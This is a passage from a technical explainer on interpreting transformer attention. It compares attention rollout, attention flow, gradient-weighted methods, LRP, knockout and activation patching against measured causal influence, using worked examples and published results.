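A position can also receive content from a token it never attends to directly. Suppose a text has three tokens and a model has two layers with one head each. In layer 1, position 2 puts all its attention on position 1, and every other position attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 puts all its attention on position 2, and every other position attends only to itself. Position 3 can now hold content from token 1, even though the weight from position 3 to position 1 is zero in both layers and therefore zero in the average.

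Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to capture such indirect links. They treat a layer as adding the attention-weighted vectors of all positions to what each position already holds, so the layer multiplies the vectors by $\bar{A} + I$, where $\bar{A}$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads and $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream. Dividing by 2 makes the rows sum to 1 again. Rollout multiplies the resulting matrices through the layers:

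$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I \qquad\qquad R^{(l)} = \hat{A}^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}, \quad R^{(0)} = I$$

Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the scores of all paths from a position back to an input token, and a path's score is the product of the weights along it. In the example, the path from position 3 to token 1 has a weight of 0.5 in each layer, so its score is 0.25.

| Scores for position 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
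|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over layers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mean, with the two layers swapped | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rollout, with the two layers swapped | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product without the identity matrix | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we swap the layers, position 3 attends to position 2 before any information from token 1 has reached position 2, so token 1 can't influence position 3. Rollout then gives token 1 a score of zero for position 3, but averaging over layers gives the same result in either order.

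The last row shows why the identity matrix matters. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, study transformers that process networks of linked items, such as web pages, instead of words. They average over heads but multiply the plain attention matrices of successive layers, because attention patterns differed more between layers than between heads. Their product omits the identity matrix, even though their models also add each layer's output to the existing vector. In the example, this method would give token 1 the entire score for position 3 and token 3 nothing.

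### Induction heads

Induction heads are a real example of two-step attention. Suppose a model has to predict the next word after "The brass keys are old, but the brass". In an early layer, a head at "keys" attends to the previous token and copies the information that it was "brass". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "brass" uses that information to put a high weight on "keys", the token that followed the first "brass". The head then copies "keys", which makes that word more likely to come next.

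The head attends from the second "brass" to "keys" because the word before "keys" is also "brass". It would do the same with two nonsense words that appeared in the same pattern, so the high weight is not evidence that the model connects brass with keys in meaning.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in how models learn from examples in a prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tests this in widely used models by removing the 1% or 3% of heads that attend most strongly to what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. It concludes that induction heads are essential for learning from a few examples, and that they also work when the match is only approximate.

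Rollout describes this case better than the average does, but still not correctly. If each layer has only one head, and each head puts all its attention on one token, the numbers are the same as in the three-token example. The first "brass" and "keys" each get 0.25, so rollout does show that the first "brass" was involved. But "keys" supplies the content that the induction head copies, while the first "brass" only makes the head's query match the key at that position. Rollout takes the attention weights as given and follows content. It gives the first "brass" a score because information about it is stored where the head reads, even if the head copies none of it. Changing the first "brass" to another word would still remove the match and could change the prediction.

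A position can also represent more than its own token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a second kind of induction head, which attends to the last token of a multi-token word and copies the whole word. When they ablated the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. If the tokenizer splits "cabinet", a high weight on its last token could concern the entire word. Summing the weights over a word's tokens, as Clark and colleagues did, captures this link, but looking only at the first token would miss it.

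### Attention flow and the first tests

Rollout scores shrink with each layer a path crosses. If content passes through four layers with a weight of 0.5 in each, the path scores 0.0625. Abnar and Zuidema therefore proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and a position in a higher layer. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the four-layer path has a flow of 0.5.

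In the three-token example, each token has a flow of 0.5 to position 3. The scores add up to 1.5 because the method computes the maximum separately for each token, so two tokens can use the same pipe. Flow therefore tends to give similar scores to a whole group of tokens, while rollout separates them more sharply. Flow also takes much longer to compute. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimates, doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

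They tested both methods on their small verb-number model, which has six layers of eight heads and was right 96% of the time. The model bases its answer on the final vector of a special marker. For 2,000 sentences, they compared the marker's attention to each token with the effect of blanking that token out. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
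| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are far better than the plain weights. But the weights from layer 1 alone do almost as well, at 0.69. This fits the measurements on BERT, since positions in the first layer still represent their own tokens. An analyst who read only layer 1 would therefore have needed neither method. An average over all six layers would have mixed these informative weights with four or five layers of nearly uninformative ones.

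The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 is odd, because rollout differs from the weights there only by the identity matrix. Adding this matrix raises the marker's own score but doesn't change the order of the other tokens. The correlation must therefore depend heavily on where the marker ranks, and that rank is weak evidence about the words. Results also varied between sentences, with a spread of 0.24 around the average of 0.71.

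The improvement did not carry over to a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then compared the same three scores with input gradients on 100 sentences. The correlations in the last layer were 0.09 for the weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Using gradients as the reference can't explain such low correlations, because the same comparison gave 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the verb model.

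Both methods also inherit the problems of averaging over heads, which Abnar and Zuidema did "for simplicity".

### Where rollout leads in a deep model

Rollout gives attention and the residual stream equal weight in every layer. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* splits rollout by the number of attention steps on each path. In each layer, content either passes through attention or stays in the residual stream, so a model with $N$ layers has $2^N$ combinations, of which $\binom{N}{k}$ have exactly $k$ attention steps. The component with one step is the mean of the attention weights over all heads and layers. Averaged attention is therefore the part of rollout that excludes all indirect links.

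If attention counts for half at each of 12 layers, one-step paths have only 12/4,096, or 0.3%, of the total score, and paths with three or more steps have 98%. If attention instead counted for 19%, roughly the share that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for other positions in BERT, one-step paths would have 22% and those with three or more steps 41%. The equal split therefore makes content seem to move between positions much more than it probably does.

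In a masked model, so many steps also push the score towards the first token. Abnar and Zuidema, who worked only with unmasked models, warned of this bias. The first position can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there. If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and any earlier tokens, rollout gives position 3 scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 for the three tokens after two layers. After 12 layers, the first token has 0.94. The score moves there faster if the first token is an attention sink. If every other position gives it a weight of 0.6 in every layer, rollout halves this to 0.3, and the share of the score left on other tokens after 28 layers is $0.7^{28}$, or about 0.00005.

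Real models behave much like this. *Order-Level Attention Similarity* plots rollout for two texts in BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. In all six models, nearly all of the score falls on a few unimportant tokens, such as Llama's start marker, and the pattern hardly changes between the two texts. Two texts are a small sample, but the arithmetic above suggests that the result would hold generally for Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, which use a causal mask. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have no such mask, so the sinks themselves must be responsible for the concentration in those models.

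The same study measures how much information about the text each component retains. A classifier trained on attention maps from four models had to identify which of 1,000 texts a map from a model of another family came from. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, it was right 28% of the time with rollout, 53% with one-step paths, 67% with two-step paths and 77% with three-step paths. Indirect attention therefore carries information about the text, but in rollout, paths with many more steps obscure it.

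The plain mean did best for grammar. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* trained a network to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on, using only the attention map. With BERT's maps, the network found the right word 81% of the time from the plain mean and 46% from rollout. With Llama 3.2, the figures were 63% and 54%. Before training, however, the procedure set extreme values in each row to zero, which removes many sinks. A trained network can also use patterns that an analyst looking for high scores would miss. These results show that the mean contains grammatical information, but not whether the model uses it.

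### Measuring each layer before multiplying

Rollout also assumes that the feed-forward parts can be left out, since they work on each position separately and can't move content between positions. But they can still amplify or erase content that has already arrived. If a position holds content from "keys" and "cabinet" and the feed-forward part erases the content from "cabinet", rollout still gives both words a score in all later layers. Rollout scores are also never negative, so when one path adds information to a position and another removes it, the two scores add up even though the effects cancel.

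Several methods replace the matrix of halves with measurements of what each layer does, then multiply through the layers as before. *GlobEnc* (2022) uses vector lengths and includes the residual stream and both layer normalizations in a BERT layer. It reports that the two normalizations counteract each other, so including only one distorts the result. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) proposes ALTI, which scores a source by how close its contribution is to the attention block's full output.

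In an earlier example, three tokens contributed the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). ALTI measures distance by adding the absolute differences in each entry, so the three vectors are 3, 4 and 1 away from the output. The token that contributed (−2, 0) now ranks last instead of second because its vector points away from the output. The token that contributed (0, 1) ranks first because its vector is closest to the output, even though it is the shortest. ALTI takes direction into account, but it can only give an opposing contribution a low score, not a negative one.

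Neither method includes the feed-forward part itself, but Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vectors to zero in one layer, does. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, which introduced Value Zeroing, compared the methods on its sentences about grammatical agreement. It combined each method's scores over BERT's layers using rollout, then computed their rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each token.

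| Score | Original BERT | BERT trained further on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Lengths, residual stream and first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Rollout with attention weights does worse than random scores here, although it reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's test with a similar task and kind of ablation. Their model was small and had learned only verb number, while BERT has strong sinks. In the study's one plotted example, the attention-based scores concentrate on BERT's start marker, so sinks are a likely reason for the difference. In the same example, blanking out "pictures", the subject of the verb, removed almost all of the model's confidence, and Value Zeroing ranked that word highest.

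Surprisingly, GlobEnc does worse than vector lengths alone, even though it accounts for more of the layer. *GlobEnc* reports better results for its own method, but it measures accuracy against gradients. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* questions whether gradients are a reliable reference, since different versions of them often disagree. Blanking out tokens is the better test of influence because it measures an actual change in the output, although it produces unusual text.

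Value Zeroing is the best of these methods on this task, but its correlation of 0.31 is still low. This may be partly because it relies on rollout to combine the layers. Multiplying the scores assumes that an effect in one layer passes to the next in proportion to its size, which isn't necessarily true. The tests also cover only BERT and similar models that attend in both directions.

### Adding gradients to attention flow

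In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) build on attention flow rather than rollout and change its capacities. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over heads. A large weight that hardly affects the output therefore adds little capacity.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also compute one flow from all final positions to all input tokens, but maximizing this flow may not give each token a definite score. Suppose position 2 can pass on 0.5 in total and can draw up to 0.5 from each of tokens 1 and 2. The maximum is 0.5, but it could come from token 1, token 2 or any mix of the two. (Abnar and Zuidema computed a separate maximum for each token, which gives each a definite score of 0.5.) Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that rises steeply as the flow in any pipe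 approaches zero or its capacity. This leaves exactly one solution, which in the example gives each token about 0.25.

They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. But they define the value of a group of tokens as the sum of their flows, so each token adds its own flow whatever the group, which rules out interactions between tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the scores match the effect of removing tokens on the output.

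They tested this by masking the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in a text, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaging the fall in the probability of the model's original answer. A larger average fall means the method found more influential tokens.

| Score | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Amazon (product reviews) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
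| Attention weights | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, weights only | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, gradients only | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow, weights times gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout identified less influential tokens than the plain attention weights did on four of the five datasets. This result and the one on BERT are good evidence that rollout is not a reliable correction, even though it follows indirect links that the plain weights miss. Flow based on weights alone did somewhat better than the plain weights on four datasets.

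The full method beat every other method Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tried, except on Yelp, where two methods that also use the model's output scored slightly higher. Gradients alone outperformed weights alone on four of the five datasets, with the largest gap on IMDB (0.491 to 0.313). Much of the improvement therefore comes from measuring how the output responds to each attention weight, which neither the average nor rollout does. They tested only classifiers that can attend in both directions, and the full method's calculation becomes slow for long texts.

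## Attention weight and causal influence

The fourth premise is that the content one position takes from another changes the model's output. Averages, rollout and vector lengths can't test this, because they describe a single run, and the premise is about what would happen if the content were missing. Researchers test it by changing the input or something inside the model and rerunning it. The question they answer depends on what they change, so a token can look decisive in one test and irrelevant in another.

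### Three interventions

The simplest intervention is to delete a token or blank it out, as in the earlier checks of token scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the resulting fall in the output, called the leave-one-out score, as its reference for a token's importance. The score includes the token's effects through every route, including those through other positions. It can show that "keys" matters for the choice of "are", but not which position passed the information on. Computing it takes one extra model run per token.

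A second intervention blocks the attention between two positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call it attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In every head of a chosen layer, they set the score from one position to the other to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The weight becomes zero, and the softmax spreads the lost weight over the remaining tokens. Value Zeroing also removes the blocked token's content but leaves the other weights unchanged. Geva and colleagues say the two methods have the same blocking effect, but the results can differ. The table applies both methods to the worked example from the start, assuming that the model's score for "are" is the first entry of the head's output minus the second.

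| Intervention | Weights on keys, cabinet, are | Head output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (2.84, 1.16) | 1.68 |
| Value of "keys" set to zero | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.18, 1.16) | −0.98 |
| Attention to "keys" blocked | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | (0.54, 3.46) | −2.92 |

Setting the value to zero lowers the score by 2.66, and blocking lowers it by 4.60. The difference comes from the extra attention to "cabinet", so blocking partly measures the effect of giving other tokens more weight. This side effect can be very large with attention sinks, since blocking a start marker with a weight of 0.9 multiplies all the other weights in the row by ten.

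Activation patching, the third intervention, copies an internal vector from a run on one input into a run on another. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, measures its effect as

$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{f(\text{patched}) - f(\text{second input})}{f(\text{first input}) - f(\text{second input})}$$

Suppose the score of "are" minus that of "is" is 3 after "The keys to the cabinet" and −2 after "The key to the cabinet". If copying the vector at "cabinet" from the first run into the second raises this difference from −2 to 1, the patch effect is 3/5, or 0.6. So at that depth, the position of "cabinet" holds much of the information that separates the two sentences, whichever token it came from. Geva and colleagues similarly distinguish restoring vectors, which shows where information is located, from knockout, which shows where it moves. Patching also avoids broken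 English, since both inputs are real sentences, but it can only detect information that differs between them.

These interventions also differ in how they treat indirect effects. Suppose a head at "cabinet" reads the plural from "keys" and adds 2 to the score of "are". Another head adds 1 by reading the plural from "to", which had copied it from "keys" in an earlier layer. Deleting "keys" lowers the score by 3, which is the total effect. Blocking the attention from "cabinet" to "keys" lowers it by 2, which is the direct effect. An analyst needs the direct effect to judge whether a link between two positions matters, and the total effect to judge whether a word matters.

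### Equal weights with opposite effects

The best-known study to separate direct from indirect effects is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which worked out how the smallest GPT-2 completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the examples, with an average difference of 3.56 between their logits, the scores that enter the final softmax.

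To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, then copied a single head's output from the second run into the first. They held every other head at its original output, so the copied output could affect the prediction directly or through feed-forward parts, but not through another head. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. They then looked for the heads that influence these, and kept working backwards until they had a circuit of 26 heads. The table shows part of it.

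| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Effect on the score of "Mary" over "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise it |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower it |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Raise it indirectly |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Raise it indirectly |

The three name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Within these heads, attention weight is a good guide to influence. The more attention a name gets, the more the head raises its score, with a correlation above 0.81. But two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. According to Wang and colleagues, they otherwise share all the properties of name movers. If one head of each kind puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", and the name mover adds 3 to the name's score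 while the negative name mover subtracts 3, the average weight is 0.6 but the net effect is zero. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John", and the information they copy from it steers the name movers away from that name. An averaged score would link the final "to" with both names without showing that the link to "John" is used to rule that name out.

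At the second "John", the S-inhibition heads mainly read a pointer to an earlier position, not the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones from altered sentences. Randomizing the information about which name occurred twice reduced the model's preference for "Mary" from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the information about where the first "John" stood changed the preference to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". The attention weight on the second "John" is causally important, but assuming that a position stands for its token would give the wrong reason for this.

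### Backups that hide an influence

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Some that had barely affected the output began to copy "Mary", and one of the negative heads switched to raising its score. A researcher who had only removed the name movers might have concluded that they hardly matter, although they had the largest positive direct effects in the intact model. Path patching avoids this mistake because it holds the other heads fixed.

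Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, warn that this kind of redundancy can make an important component look unimportant. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a connection, since another component may have compensated for its removal. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learned such backups because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

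Testing connections together would help, but there are too many possible sets to try them all. The 26-head circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's preference of 3.56. Their explanation therefore leaves out some of what the model can do when parts of it fail.

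How one disables a head also matters. Setting its output to zero can disturb later parts of the model that rely on its usual output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead replaced the output with the head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that the head is outputting a name.

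The study found the circuit in one small model, using sentences built from templates. In the next larger GPT-2, a preliminary analysis again found only a few heads that directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. The study therefore shows that equal weights can have opposite effects, but not how often they do in ordinary text.

### Blocking attention in factual recall

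Attention knockout gives its clearest results on factual questions. Geva and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 prompts each, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then blocked the last position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words. They did this in one window of neighbouring layers at a time, moving the window through the model.

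Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify the kind of fact needed, cut it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the kind of fact therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. Averaging attention over all layers combines layers where a connection is critical with layers where blocking it has much less effect.

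The last position also reads more from the subject than the word itself, because by the middle layers the vector at the subject's last token holds many facts about the subject. In GPT-2, "Iron Man" brought up words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Most of this information comes from the early feed-forward parts. Switching them off at that position reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off the attention parts reduced it by less than 30%.

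Heads in the upper layers then pick out the fact needed to complete the prompt. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one layer's attention part already pointed most strongly to the final answer. That share fell to 30% when the last position couldn't attend to the subject. Before the heads selected it, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words the subject's vector pointed to. A high weight from "by" to "Music" can thus be the step that retrieves "Apple", which isn't in the prompt.

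Even with knockout, the last position can still get information about the subject if the layer below the blocked window has already copied it to another position. Geva and colleagues blocked 9 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J to reduce this leakage. Because some may remain, their figures are more likely to understate the subject's influence than to overstate it, apart from the side effect of redistributed attention. The roles of attention and feed-forward layers also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers to recall at the last token of the subject.

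These experiments are strong evidence that attention between particular positions can determine the output. They are weaker evidence for inferring influence from the weights, because Geva and colleagues chose which connections to block based on their role in the prompt and didn't test whether connections with higher weights had larger effects.

### Estimating a removal from the gradient

Testing every connection separately is rarely feasible. BERT's base version computes 1.44 million attention weights for a text of 100 tokens. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the rate at which the output changes with each of them. Let $f$ be the output as a function of one weight $A_{ij}$, with the other weights in the row held fixed. If $f$ is roughly a straight line between $A_{ij}$ and zero, then

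$$f(A_{ij}) - f(0) \approx A_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The product of weight and gradient therefore estimates how much the output would fall without the connection. In the worked example, the score rises by 4 for each unit of attention to "keys", so the estimate is 0.665 × 4 = 2.66. This is exactly the drop from setting the value of "keys" to zero, because the score in this example depends linearly on the weights. Knockout also redistributes that attention to the other two tokens, so estimating its effect requires subtracting what the redistributed attention contributes. The other two tokens' gradients, −4 and 0, average −2.92 under their new weights, so the estimate becomes 0.665 × (4 + 2.92) = 4.60, which matches the drop found above.

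The product of the attention weight and the gradient has a sign, so unlike the weight alone, it can distinguish a name mover from a negative name mover. It fails to estimate the effect of removing a connection when the output levels off. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of attention until the weight reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. At a weight of 0.8, the gradient is zero and so is the estimate, but removing the connection would lower the output from 1 to 0. Averaging the gradient over all weights from 0 to 0.8 gives 1.25, and 0.8 × 1.25 recovers the true drop of 1. For this reason, the Integrated Gradients method averages gradients between a reference input and the real one, though this requires more passes through the model.

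Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, build gradients into a method that otherwise resembles rollout. They object that plain averaging over layers blurs the signal and that rollout gives the same scores whichever answer one wants to explain. For each layer, they replace rollout's $I + \bar{A}$ with

$$I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} \left(\nabla A^{(h)} \odot R^{(h)}\right)^+$$

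where $\nabla A^{(h)}$ holds the gradients of the chosen answer's score with respect to head $h$'s weights, $R^{(h)}$ holds a second measure of importance called relevance, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative products to zero. The method still averages over heads, but a connection that doesn't affect the answer now adds almost nothing, however much attention it gets.

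Discarding negative products loses part of the information in the gradient. If one head raises the answer's score by 3 through "Mary" and another lowers it by 2, the mean effect per head is 0.5, but the method counts the second head as 0, which gives a mean of 1.5. Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over earlier methods on image classifiers and on a text benchmark. The text benchmark measures how well a method finds the passages that people marked as the reason for a decision, so it tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

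Layer-wise relevance propagation computes relevance by dividing the output score among the inputs, working backward one layer at a time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in each layer add up to the original score. In a purely linear network, the result equals the leave-one-out score, according to You and colleagues. Attention is nonlinear because a head multiplies values by weights that also depend on the text, so the method needs a rule for dividing the credit between the values and the weights.

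You et al. compare two such rules. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the values. AttnLRP, from 2024, gives half the credit to the weights and passes that half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. For an induction head that attends from the second "brass" to "keys", CP-LRP credits only the content that the head copies. AttnLRP can also credit the first "brass", which made the key match the query. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version of AttnLRP that multiplies the input by a modified gradient and needs only one backward pass.

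A drawback of equal splitting is that each number's score depends on the order of multiplication, as You et al. illustrate with 2, 3 and 4. If the network first computes 2 × 3, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12 of the total 24. If it first computes 3 × 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives all three the same score in either order, because setting any of them to zero removes the entire 24.

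They also compared both rules with leave-one-out scores for BERT on film reviews. CP-LRP agreed with these scores better, although AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that insert or delete the highest-scoring inputs. Treating the weights as fixed helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. partly blame the softmax rule, which relies on a gradient. When several tokens have large and similar scores, a small change hardly affects the weights, but removing a token can change the output a lot. The gradient misses this larger effect for the same reason as in the example where the output levels off. For an important claim about one connection, removing the connection is safer than estimating the effect of removing it.

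### Where attention and influence diverge

In Konda's model, an influential position can receive almost no attention. Konda trained a small transformer with two layers of four heads on elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory. Each input is a list of 128 numbers computed from a curve, and the model assigns the curve to one of two classes with over 98% accuracy. Many numbers at composite positions can be calculated from those at prime positions. For example, the number at position 6 can be calculated from those at 2 and 3. The table compares patch effects with attention from the marker the model uses for its decision, in one head of the first layer.

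| Position | Patch effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 has the largest effect but receives almost no attention in this head, and position 11, which receives the most, isn't among the ten most influential positions. Attention does match the broad pattern of influence. Seven of the ten most influential positions are primes, and in 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attend more to primes than to composites. Konda concludes that attention shows that primes matter but not which ones, and relates this to earlier experiments on recurrent classifiers.

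The case is weaker than it looks in the table. Another head may attend to position 31, and all the patch effects are small. The low score for position 11 is also somewhat at odds with another of Konda's results. The neuron that best separates the two classes weights the primes almost exactly in the order given by a known formula, $\log p / p$, which is about twice as large for 11 as for 31. If that neuron is as important as Konda argues, position 11 should have a clear effect. Its low score may be partly noise, or positive and negative effects may have cancelled in the average over 200 pairs of curves.

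Dangal and Shakya changed attention directly by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, in every head and layer of four models. If attention to these function words helped a model use earlier text, more of it should have improved predictions. With the largest constant, attention at a distance of 5 tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Predictions from GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly at any distance, and those from the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA got worse by up to 5 percentage points on their measure. OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 at longer ones, which they describe as a net effect of about zero.

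All of these models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and the results for each LLaMA rest on two runs. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at 5 tokens, so adding the constant may have had little effect on attention at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where they report no benefit. Even at 5 tokens the shift is modest, considering that adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. The experiment is evidence against the idea that these models would predict better if they attended more to function words. It doesn't show that the attention they already pay to them is useless, since reducing it could still make their predictions worse.

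A second experiment is harder to interpret. Dangal and Shakya placed four invented facts in a text and checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. LLaMA's average attention falls more steeply with distance, which should make its retrieval worse, so this is the expected result if attention affects retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya consider it the opposite. Better evidence for their view is that OPT's success rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while its average attention fell. Even this is uncertain, because the distance between the facts also changed.

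Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of how much a model relies on its input-specific attention weights, in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* They computed each head's average attention matrix over many texts and used that fixed matrix for every input. The attention from position 8 to position 5, for example, was then the same whatever words stood there. They did this in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, froze the models, and trained a new classifier on top for each of six tasks. With every head fixed, performance fell by 8% on average and by no more than 20% on any task. With half of the heads fixed, it fell little or not at all.

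Many heads attend by position. About 90% of the fixed matrices mostly linked tokens with themselves or their neighbours, about 40% put most of their weight on BERT-style special tokens, and some did both. For such heads, the weight between two particular words is weak evidence about those words, and replacing it with the usual weight for their positions barely affects the model's performance.

The fixed matrices still mix positions, and the values they carry still depend on the text, so the result doesn't mean that content from other positions is unimportant. When Hassid and colleagues let each token in RoBERTa attend only to itself, the model's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.04. The new classifier could also compensate for some of the damage from fixing the attention, and tasks such as judging sentiment may not require precise links between words.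 Models that originally performed better lost more when their attention was fixed, so the weights for particular texts probably contribute to their success. The study didn't include models that write text.

### Where they agree

We can expect some connection between attention weight and causal influence because the weight scales what a head copies from a token. If a token's weight is near zero in every head, the token contributes little directly, unless its value vectors are very long. However, a high weight does not guarantee that the token contributes much.

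Heavy-Hitter Oracle and SnapKV save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of tokens that have received little attention. If a model still works afterwards, the discarded entries mattered little for what it wrote next. The tokens themselves may still have mattered, because other positions may already have copied their content. The result also doesn't show that every token kept was important. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Llama-2 broke down without its first four tokens but worked almost as well with four line breaks in their place, which suggests that the original content of those tokens mattered little. Dangal and Shakya warn that such methods may discard tokens that still matter, but their experiments didn't remove any stored tokens.

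In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison, using whole sentences. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took 20 of its solutions to difficult mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, and measured each sentence's importance in three ways.

For the first, attention, they averaged each head's weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences, then averaged the attention each sentence received from later sentences at least four places away. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few sentences. They used the 16 heads with the most concentrated attention.

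For the second measure, resampling, they let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. To avoid counting rewordings, they kept only those continuations from before the sentence that began with a sentence different in meaning from the original. For the third, suppression, they blocked attention to a sentence in every head and layer and measured how much the model's predictions for the tokens of each later sentence changed.

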